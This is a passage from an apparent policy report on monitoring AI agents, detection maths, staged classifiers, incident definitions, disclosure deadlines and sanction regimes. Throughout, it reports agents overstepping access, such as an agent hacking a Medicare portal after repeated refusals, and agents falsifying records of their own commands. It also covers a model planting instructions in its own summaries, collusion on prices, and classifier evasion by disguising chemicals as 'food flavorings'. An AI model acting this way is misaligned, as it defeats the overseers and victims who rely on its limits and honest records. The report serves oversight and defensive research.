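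It may need to keep these logs for longer than usual. According to the Mitiga executive, companies typically delete them after 90 days. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police, and nobody detected this for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, which would have left six days to save the evidence. Google took about four months to confirm that Gemini had breached three companies. The US federal baseline, which requires logs to remain searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, would have covered all of these cases.

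### Why rare harm produces so many false alarms

Even with complete records, harmful actions are hard to find because they are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day, so only about 1% of alerts would be real. Reviewing every alert at five minutes each would take about 105 eight-hour shifts a day.

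The company could add a second, more careful check that examines only the alerts. If it passes on 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 194 alerts, and nearly half are real.

| Invented example, per day | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 99 | 94 |
| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1% | 48% |
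| Eight-hour shifts needed for review | 105 | 2 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 6 |

The second check saves 103 shifts, at the cost of missing five more harmful actions.

This calculation assumes that the two checks err independently. In practice, a legitimate action that triggers the first check is probably unusual, such as a very large refund, and may trigger the second check too. If the second check forwarded 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, reviewers would face about 2,100 alerts, less than 5% of them real, and would need 22 shifts.

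The quality of review also depends on how much there is to review. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of professionals in security operations centres experience burnout, and that analysts routinely miss important signals among thousands of daily alerts. Reviewers of agents may also need specialist knowledge, for example to judge whether a bank's agent rejected a customer for a defensible or discriminatory reason.

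Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If alerts exceed it, the company should slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. They also recommend planting known failures among the alerts to see whether reviewers notice them.

The October practices suggest placing canaries in an agent's environment, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A canary is an alarm that produces very few false positives, such as a fake password in a folder that no agent has any reason to open. Any use of the password is a strong sign that something has gone wrong, but a canary can't detect an agent that does harm without leaving its permitted area.

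### What staged checking costs

Anthropic uses staged checking to stop people from getting dangerous information, particularly about weapons, from its models. Its first Constitutional Classifiers were separate models that screened what users typed and what Claude wrote. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that they added 23.7% to the computation required, an overhead that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated from the amount of text each classifier would have to process. The new system would add roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

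*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's progress and compares four designs by how much computing they need and how often testers found a serious way around them.

| Design | Cost, with the first design at 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both sides together | 150 | 0.0089 |
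| A small classifier, then a larger one for flagged exchanges | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| A probe, then a classifier for flagged exchanges | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

The probe in the last design adds almost no computation because it is a simple calculation on internal activity the model already produces as it writes. During a month of tests on real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Its overhead is 3.5% of the original 23.7%, or about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's "roughly 1%".

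Staging accounts for only part of the saving. The third design cost 5.4 times less than the second, but the updated larger classifier alone had already cut the cost by a factor of three.

The final design also benefits from combining monitors whose errors are more independent. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than combining two classifiers.

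Srikumar and Nguyen cite the fall to 1% as a model for monitoring agents, but it may not carry over. These classifiers look for dangerous content in a conversation, whereas an agent's harmful action can look ordinary. The shop's second refund was identical to the first and was wrong only because it followed the first. Cunningham and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when attackers had the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that read only the answer. Reading the user's messages and the model's answers together halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but raised the cost by 50%. Monitoring an agent may require much more context, because its session can last for hours and involve several systems.

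A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity. The model's provider has this access, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model. A shop that rents a closed model does not, so it has to build its first stage from something else, such as simple rules about amounts and destinations.

*Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra use tools, and that OpenAI describes the computing power required as significant. The paper also points out that in a staged system, the stronger classifier examines only the actions that the first classifier flags. It therefore can't catch any that the first one misses.

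A check that runs before an action can prevent that action, but it slows down every action. To avoid this delay, OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning-based check in parallel with the model. A parallel check may flag a payment only after the money has gone, so it is better suited to reversible actions.

### Monitoring by risk, and sampling

A company can't examine everything its agents do equally closely. The US government had a similar problem with its computer logs. After several agencies found they lacked the records to investigate the SolarWinds hack, a 2021 directive required agencies to keep far more data. In May 2026 the White House budget office replaced the directive because keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies, according to Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data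 logging* (2026). CISA now advises agencies to decide which logs must stay quickly searchable and move the rest to cheaper storage.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend the same approach for agents, arguing that companies should monitor high-stakes deployments heavily and others lightly, rather than basing the level of monitoring on engineering budgets. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and have people review actions that are irreversible, are novel or affect outsiders. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If that share held for the company with 10 million daily actions, 80,000 a day would be irreversible, and the same detector would raise only about 80 false alarms among them.

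An agent's risk is hard to judge, but its access is a better guide than its assigned task. Srikumar and Nguyen contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that checks loan applications. They also mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker send an email instructing the assistant to extract a user's sensitive files. Even an office assistant can be risky, depending on which files it can open and who can write to it.

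A company also has to know which agents exist, and employees can now build their own with simple tools. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) suggests bringing such an agent under formal control once it interacts with company systems, works across teams or does anything with serious consequences.

For low-risk work, a company can examine a random sample, as network engineers do when they log, for example, one in every 1,000 packets. Sampling detects common problems well but often misses rare ones. If 100 of the company's 10 million daily actions were harmful, a sample of one in 1,000 would contain a harmful action on only about one day in ten. If a faulty update raised the number of harmful actions to 10,000 a day, the sample would contain about ten of them, and reviewers would probably notice. Sampling whole sessions is better than sampling single actions because some failures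 show up only in the sequence of actions.

The company can't use random sampling to confirm that the detector catches 99% of harmful actions. Only about one in 10 million unflagged actions is harmful, so finding one would take a sample too large to be practical. The company has to plant test cases instead, and these cover only the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of.

### Automatic limits

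Some failures happen too fast for human reviewers to stop. A circuit breaker is an automatic limit that halts an agent when it acts too often or spends too much. Stock exchanges use a similar mechanism to pause trading after a sharp fall in prices. Reid and colleagues recommend limits on how many sub-agents can run at once, how often they call outside services and how much computing power they use.

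Suppose the shop's agent normally issues 30 refunds an hour, averaging $40 each. A software fault makes it issue one every two seconds. If a person notices after two hours, as in the Meta case, the agent will have paid out $144,000. A limit of 60 refunds an hour would stop it after two minutes, when it had paid out $2,400.

The breaker can catch failures that no detector recognises, because it doesn't have to identify the refunds as wrong. It will also stop legitimate work, for instance when the shop recalls a popular product and hundreds of customers ask for refunds. And it won't catch an agent that pays one fraudulent refund an hour. The shop must enforce the limit outside the agent. It must also apply the limit to all copies combined, because otherwise 100 copies could each stay just below it.

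A breaker can also trip when monitoring itself fails. The October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity. This prevents an agent from working unobserved, but a broken monitor can then halt a business, so a hospital, for example, would probably need staff who could take over the agent's work.

### A shared format for traces

A trace is the record of one task from start to finish. When a task crosses several companies, each may record its part differently, and an investigator has to reconcile the records. Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for recording which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* suggests that investigators also need the prompt, the agent's authority, its configuration and a record of where its output went next. It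 advises companies to feed this information into their existing security tools, warning that nobody would watch a separate console for agents.

Such traces are themselves a risk to privacy. A full trace of a clinic's booking agent could contain patients' symptoms, which a thief could then learn from the logs without breaking into the medical records. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want the format to specify from the start what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it. FedRAMP's *Monitoring, Logging, and Auditing* (2026), part of the US government's rules for cloud services, offers a model for deciding who can read logs. It includes an optional measure under which staff can read log data only when their role requires it, with access depending on how sensitive the data is.

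One compromise would be to keep two records. The first would hold the time, agent, tool, type of data and result, and many people could use it. The second would hold the text itself, but fewer people could see it and it would be deleted sooner. Deleting the text early protects patients but may leave an attack unexplained, because an investigator needs the text to find a planted instruction.

Work on monitoring agents is still at an early stage, as NIST's plans show. The agency intends to examine how its log management guidance should change for AI and may develop common practices for tracing AI systems, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

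### From one company's agents to a population

The monitoring described so far covers one company's agents. To monitor a population of agents, somebody has to combine signals from many companies. Suppose 300 companies use the same poisoned tool, which connects to an attacker's server once a day at each company. Each company notices about 50 unexplained connections a day, almost all of them harmless, so none has any particular reason to investigate that one. If they all submitted the addresses to a common pool, the attacker's address would appear 300 times. Some harmless addresses, such as those of popular update services, would also be common, but the pool's operator could learn to filter them out. The companies would not need to share customer data or full traces.

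Model providers could do some of this for their own customers, and payment networks could do it for purchases. Companies in several industries already share warnings about cyberattacks through centres known as ISACs. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records a proposal from the Agentic Futures Initiative to use these centres for agents, and proposals from Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network for a public database of AI vulnerabilities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of continuous exchange from formally notifying an authority after an incident.

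Governments could also help with monitoring. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that public agencies should work with developers early to understand how agents behave, and suggests that technical methods may make it possible to study real agents' logs without exposing users. But whoever ran a large pool of logs would learn a lot about companies and their customers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for agent IDs, activity logs and real-time monitoring, discusses the risks of weakening privacy and concentrating power.

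Regular public reports would reveal less about individuals. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a proposal for "model deployment cards", which came out of a workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Developers already publish model cards, but these rely mainly on tests before release. A deployment card would report, perhaps every quarter, what happened after release. It could include figures on misuse, successful jailbreaks, cheating and reliability in external use, and on attempts by agents inside the developer's own company to escape their environment or collude. Some of this might be available only to auditors or regulators.

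Hadfield and colleagues think the cards would be easy to produce, since developers already have most of the data. The figures would be harder to interpret. If a developer's detector improved from catching 50% of cheating to catching 90%, the developer's card would show 80% more cheating even if the model had not changed. Companies that looked less carefully would therefore appear safer unless each card stated how many sessions the developer examined, how it defined each behaviour and how much its detector was likely to miss.

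Even good cards would leave gaps. A developer can count the payments its model requested but not the customers who received the wrong goods. Nobody has to publish a card for an open-weight model that other people run on their own machines. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report from Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, that more than half of internet traffic was non-human and that requests from AI agents had grown by over 1,700%. These figures may be the closest thing to a measurement of the whole agent population, but they cover only requests and do not show what the agents were trying to do.

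Nobody appears to measure how many agents are running, how often they deal with agents from other organisations, how many of their actions per million cause harm, or how often agents at different companies fail on the same day for the same reason. Without these figures, a regulator could not tell whether a run of incidents meant that agents were becoming more dangerous or just more numerous.

### Constraining agents instead of watching them

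The engineers who prefer constraints to monitoring have a strong case. A payment service that refuses unapproved merchants stops a bad payment before it happens, without needing a reviewer or reading anyone's messages. If 80 of the 100 harmful actions in the earlier example were payments to unapproved merchants, the service would stop all 80, while the detector would only add them to a review queue behind thousands of false alarms.

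The incidents of July 2026 support Srikumar and Nguyen's reply that constraints cover only foreseen failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended to confine their agents, but both overlooked a way out. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, under the October practices developers should now expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

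However, detection also depends on foresight, because somebody has to decide what a detector looks for. SC Media warns that narrow rules miss new kinds of failure, while broad ones give reviewers too many alerts. Recording requires much less foresight. For example, Anthropic might never have found its models' break-ins without the records of its old test runs.

Constraints also make agents easier to monitor. An agent with fewer permissions can do fewer things that need checking, and each blocked action is a useful signal. If the refund agent suddenly tries to pay 50 unapproved accounts, the payment service will block every attempt, and the shop will learn that something is wrong before the agent finds a payment that the service allows.

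Constraints can provide most of the control needed for an agent with a narrow job. They are less useful for a personal assistant that has to open unfamiliar websites and handle whatever its user asks, because tight limits would prevent much of what people want it to do.

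## Incidents: what counts as one and who must be told

When a company finds that one of its agents has done something it should not have, it must decide whether this was an incident and whom to tell. In 2026, several AI developers took weeks or months to tell anyone. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that when OpenAI published its own disclosure rules in September, it noted that the industry had no explicit standards for such cases. The US government published a definition of an incident a month later.

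### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices that introduce the term "SI control incident". According to National Law Review (2026), this is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only measures, explicit or implicit, that set the scope of the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

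In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that existing guidance can handle AI as a target. The two kinds can overlap. If an agent breaks into another company's server, the agent's operator has a control incident and the server's owner has a cybersecurity incident. But an agent can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting outsiders without permission.

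The distinction between security incidents and control incidents affects what companies disclose. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site, and company officials knew but said nothing publicly. The takeover would probably have counted as a control incident, but according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later explained that it did not amount to a security incident.

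### Four test cases

The definition depends heavily on the word "uninstructed". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page that tells a company's purchasing agent to send out the company's supplier list. If the agent complies, this is a data breach but not a control incident, because the attacker instructed it. Excluding such cases makes sense if the aim is to learn when agents depart from their mandates on their own. But instructions do not always come from an attacker. Diario TI's *OpenAI crea un marco para informar conductas desalineadas de sus modelos* (2026) describes an experimental OpenAI model that wrote something like a prompt injection into the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. No adversary was involved, so the definition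 presumably covers this case, even if the model was later following instructions it had read.

Suppose an employee tells an agent to free up space on a server, and the agent deletes the only backups. The employee asked it to delete something and never mentioned backups, but almost any company has an implicit policy of keeping them, so this is probably a control incident. Another company might record it as a badly worded instruction.

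The shop's agent refunded a customer twice because the first confirmation never arrived. It had permission to issue refunds and bypassed no control, so its mistake is not a control incident, no matter how much it costs. But suppose the shop required approval for refunds above $100, and the agent split a $180 refund into two payments of $90 to avoid asking. The payments would look the same in the payment company's log, but this would be a control incident if it was significant enough.

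Finally, suppose two firms' agents stop competing on price, like the suppliers' agents in the online marketplace. The definition of a control incident allows for several agents, but neither agent has broken its own operator's rules. So although customers lose money, neither firm has a control incident or a near-miss to report.

The definition therefore helps detect a loss of control but misses harm that agents do within their mandates. Other guidance may cover some of that harm. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a new part of its main incident guidance for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which would fit the double refund. The price rise would still be hard to classify, since neither agent malfunctioned.

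### The ten practices

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review sorts the practices into five stages.

Under the two practices on preparation, operators should tightly limit what agents can reach and have staff rehearse what to do when those limits fail. They should watch especially for any way an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored, since the agent might then keep operating out of their sight. They should also give outsiders a way to report problems. Senior leaders should decide whether the risk is acceptable before a training run or evaluation starts.

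The two practices on detection cover monitoring and the security of the monitors. Operators should attack their own monitors to find weaknesses. They should also assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor that reads it, because a monitor that is a language model can also be vulnerable to prompt injection.

Under the next two practices, operators should preserve evidence and stop the activity when an incident occurs. The evidence includes the model's weights and any rejected tool calls. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Such cross-checks would have helped METR, whose reviewing agents ran on the same model as some of the attackers. Operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agents obtained.

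Before restarting after an incident, the operator should rebuild from a version it has verified and check that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms work. It can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not reinforce the behaviour involved or make it harder to detect.

The last three practices concern whom to tell. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems were only a route to another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should meet their legal duties to report, then voluntarily send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should tell the public "where appropriate" and as early as feasible.

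The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar about the missing identity layer objects more broadly that the practices address laboratories and leave out their victims. None of the organisations he lists as victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. A laboratory revokes only the credentials under its own control, so victims have to cancel their own and search for anything the agent left behind, such as a new connected app. The missing layer matters most to victims, because records of logins and tokens may be all they have. His company sells security to such organisations, but the objection is fair. Under the practices, a laboratory should notify victims, but the advice on what victims should do next comes from him.

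### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal evaluation that ran without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It turned to the portal early on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in San Francisco). The portal repeatedly refused its requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and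 created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it only because it searched billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August but did not write to Australia until 10 September. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

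The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that a minister admitted staff looked at the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Staff found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and began checking the claim after the weekend. On 15 September they confirmed the vulnerability, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

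The victim did not want immediate publicity either. Services Australia's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing unless both sides consented. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese also wanted investigators to find out why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

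At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

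The breach fits the October definition only because of the word "implicit". The definition concerns limits set by the operator, but the blocks that the agent bypassed belonged to Services Australia. OpenAI presumably had an implicit policy that an agent researching health spending should not hack a government server.

### When the clock should start

OpenAI's disclosure rules set deadlines for some cases but not for this kind. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared on 16 September with six reports, none of them about Medicare, and it lets any employee flag a case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex investigations have no fixed timetable, and Tom's Hardware notes that cases affecting third parties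 go on this "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Publishing a weakness before the victim repairs it invites others to exploit it, which is a good reason for some delay in telling the public but not for delay in telling the victim.

OpenAI sent its email 84 days after the Medicare breach. It is first known to have documented the breach about 55 days after it happened, and the email followed about 29 days later. If a legal deadline allowed 15 days from the event itself, OpenAI would have had to report the 18 June breach by 3 July, weeks before it seems to have known about it. Such a deadline punishes companies for failing to detect incidents, but it also gives a company that finds an old incident a reason to keep quiet, because its report would already be late.

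If the deadline runs from discovery, a company can comply. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 15 August under a 72-hour rule, or 27 August under a 15-day rule, and it would have missed both. But a company that never looks for incidents would never have to report any. A discovery rule also would not have shortened the 72 days before anyone detected the false police tip from Anthropic's model.

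The definition of discovery also matters. If the reporting period starts only when a company has confirmed the facts, the company can investigate for as long as it likes before the period begins. Google took about four months to confirm the Gemini breaches.

The deadline for notification should probably run from when a company has reasonable grounds to suspect that its agent affected someone else. A separate duty to search past runs regularly would deal with companies that don't look for incidents. Reports should give both the date of the incident and the date the company first suspected it, so that a regulator can tell slow detection from slow notification. Some early warnings will be wrong, and even a true one can take time to confirm, as when Services Australia needed five days.

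### What must be reported in California and New York

State laws already set deadlines for AI developers, but these apply to only a few events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the main definitions. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
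- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally covered incidents tied to 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, so both states cover the same small set of events, but New York requires a report within 72 hours and California within 15 days. The deadline in both states runs from when the developer learns of the incident rather than when it occurs.

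| | What it covers | Time allowed | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same four | 72 hours | Probably not covered |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Probably not covered |
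| October practices | Control incidents and near-misses | Voluntary | Covered |

The Medicare agent injured nobody, and there is no sign that it deceived OpenAI. The Hugging Face intrusion comes closer to qualifying, because agents falsified records of their own commands during a test of hacking, not of deception, but it is debatable whether that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. California's fourth category is the only one that can cover an agent's behaviour before anyone is harmed, so how officials interpret it matters a great deal.

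None of the four test cases above would be reportable in either state unless someone died or the damage was enormous, so for most agent incidents the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline does not matter. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the October hearing that it would welcome this.

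### How many incidents there have been

The Mitiga executive writes that between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 incidents of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half of them reached an outside party. Based on his own tally, he thinks the true number is most likely over 80, but he doesn't list the cases.

The laboratories' disclosures suggest that neither number means much unless readers know what is being counted. Of OpenAI's six reports of 16 September, one covers the 27 altered summaries and another covers two separate uploads of files to public websites. Anthropic's first disclosure could count as three incidents or six, depending on whether one counts organisations or test runs. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned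 agents. Either many of those cases were never made public, or single accounts cover many victims. The tally also leaves out Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that The Indian Express names among those that reported incidents months late.

OpenAI warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs or cover every case it knows about. It has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The figure of 30 is best understood as a count of what four companies had chosen or been forced to publish by October.

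### What a shared reporting system would need

Sidhu and colleagues say it is an open problem whether repeated failures should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model across many deployments. A shared system needs a rule for this. One option is to give each root cause a number and record the runs, agents and victims under it. The Hugging Face intrusion would then be one incident with about 700 agents, instead of one incident in one database and 700 in another.

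The system also needs common categories. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts alleged harm and near-harm, while the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues think such definitions must eventually be reconciled because legal duties depend on them. Classifications can vary more, since one may sort incidents by cause and another by harm. The AI Incident Database hosts several classifications, but nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

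Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near-misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. If every blocked payment counted as a near-miss, a company could file thousands of reports a day, and the authority receiving them would have as many alerts to sort through as the company's own reviewers. A workable system might require full reports only for serious near-misses and accept monthly totals for the rest.

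Reports also have to come from people outside the company that runs the agent. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A first report should be easy to file. They propose that reporters be asked only for what they can reasonably know, that they mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that the report have a number linking it to later ones. Such a form would have suited OpenAI in August, when it knew an agent had entered the portal but was still checking the details.

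People are less likely to report if doing so can harm them. Sidhu and colleagues examined the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found explicit channels for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle in only four: Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that the findings stay protected in court. This is sensible for each company, but it makes candid sharing less likely. Aviation offers a partial solution. In the United States, pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports promptly. A similar scheme for agents would need to exclude deliberate or reckless conduct, and it should never replace notice to the victim.

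The system would also need a denominator, such as the number of sessions, to calculate an incident rate. If reported incidents doubled in a year while agents' sessions tripled, the rate per session would have fallen by a third.

An incident rate also depends on its denominator. OpenAI searched billions of runs, but many may have had no internet access, and counting those would make its agents look safer than they are. A better denominator for the Medicare case would be the number of runs in which an agent with internet access met a refusal.

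Two of the investigations from July 2026 published both the number of runs that went wrong and the total number of runs. Anthropic's rate of unauthorised access was about one run in 23,500, and the UK AI Security Institute's rate of unsanctioned actions was about one in 12. The institute counted a wider range of actions under different conditions, so the rates are not directly comparable. But a database that recorded only the number of runs that went wrong would show six for Anthropic and ten for the institute.

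## Rules and sanctions for populations of agents

Reporting an incident does little to prevent the next one unless consequences follow. Human societies attach consequences to behaviour through institutions such as courts and market regulators. An institution here consists of rules and the people or software that monitor behaviour, judge whether somebody has broken a rule, and apply the consequence. Some researchers want to build institutions for agents, and one group has tested the idea in a simulated market.

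### Norms and rules

Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. A norm specifies who must or must not do something, and when, while a rule adds an "or else", a penalty for breaking the norm. For the patients' agents that reserve spare dentist's appointments, "agents must not hold more than one slot" is a norm. It becomes a rule if any agent that breaks it is shut out of the booking system for a week.

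In this view, training and prompts give agents only norms. An agent may follow a norm because training has disposed it to, but it may ignore the norm when it interferes with its task. A rule is supposed to work even on an agent without that disposition, because sanctions remove the benefit of breaking it. Training and rules differ less than this suggests, since training also uses rewards and penalties, though it applies them before deployment.

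### How large a penalty has to be

Let u(a) be an agent's payoff from an action a, and let S(a) be the penalty for that action. The institution changes the payoff to u'(a) = u(a) − S(a). If breaking a rule earns an agent 10 more than keeping it, any penalty above 10 makes breaking it less profitable than keeping it, as long as the penalty is certain.

Detection is rarely certain. If the institution catches a fraction p of violations and imposes a penalty S for each one it catches, the expected penalty is p × S, and this has to exceed the gain from the violation. With a gain of 10 and a detection rate of 20%, the penalty must be more than 50.

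The penalty must be larger if the institution sometimes penalises agents that keep the rule. If it penalises 5% of them, breaking the rule raises the risk of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%, so the penalty must exceed about 67. If it penalises 20% of both groups, no penalty will deter anyone, because obeying carries the same risk as breaking the rule.

Cheap identities are an even bigger problem. Suppose an agent can abandon its identity before it pays the penalty and register a new one for 5. It will never lose more than 5, so the violation is still profitable even if detection is certain. Raising the official penalty from 50 to 5,000 makes no difference. The institution has to make identities persistent or expensive, or collect the penalty in advance. A deposit of 60 that the agent forfeits when caught would work, because with a 20% chance of detection the expected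 loss is 12. But it would exclude people who can't tie up that much money for each agent.

### The governance graph

Pierucci and colleagues propose to implement such rules with a governance graph, which lists the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. A public, machine-readable manifest contains the graph and sets out the evidence that triggers each move, the penalties and the ways back to good standing.

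Two programs apply the manifest. The Oracle looks for violations in public data, and the Controller changes agents' standings and imposes penalties. The Controller can take only the actions the manifest lists, and it records each one in a log whose entries cannot be changed. Every entry includes a digital fingerprint of the manifest, so an auditor can tell which version of the rules applied. Because this system runs outside the model, one manifest can govern agents from different developers, and a regulator can inspect it without seeing anyone's private code.

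The version that Pierucci and colleagues tested governs simulated firms and aims to stop them from dividing a market between them.

| Standing | Effect on the firm | Where it can go next |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Trades normally | Warning, if the Oracle finds signs of market division |
| Warning | Receives a public notice but pays nothing | Active when the warning expires, or Fined if the signs persist |
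| Fined | Loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Active or Credited if it recovers, or Suspended if it does not |
| Suspended | Produces nothing for a fixed time, such as five rounds | Active when the time is up |
| Credited | Trades normally for a short probation | Active, or back to Warning if the signs return |

For example, a firm that earns $1,600 a round might begin to make almost nothing but one product. The Oracle opens a case, and the Controller moves the firm from Active to Warning. The next prompt to the model that runs the firm includes a notice that penalties will follow if the pattern continues. If it does, the firm moves to Fined and loses $560. Another violation raises the fine to $1,200. If the firm still doesn't change, the Controller may suspend it for five rounds, which costs it about $8,000 in profit, and then it returns to Active. It could have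 returned sooner by making both products again. Two rounds of recovery earn a credit, which the firm can use to reduce its fine by one level.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach scales better than checking the agents themselves. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and any pair might behave badly together. The designers have to verify the graph only once, and the monitoring work then grows in proportion to the number of agents.

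This comparison seems too favourable. Collusion involves several agents, so an Oracle may also have to compare agents with one another, unless it can detect collusion from a market-wide statistic. The designers also can't confirm that the penalties are large enough without knowing how much groups of agents could gain by colluding.

### The Cournot experiment

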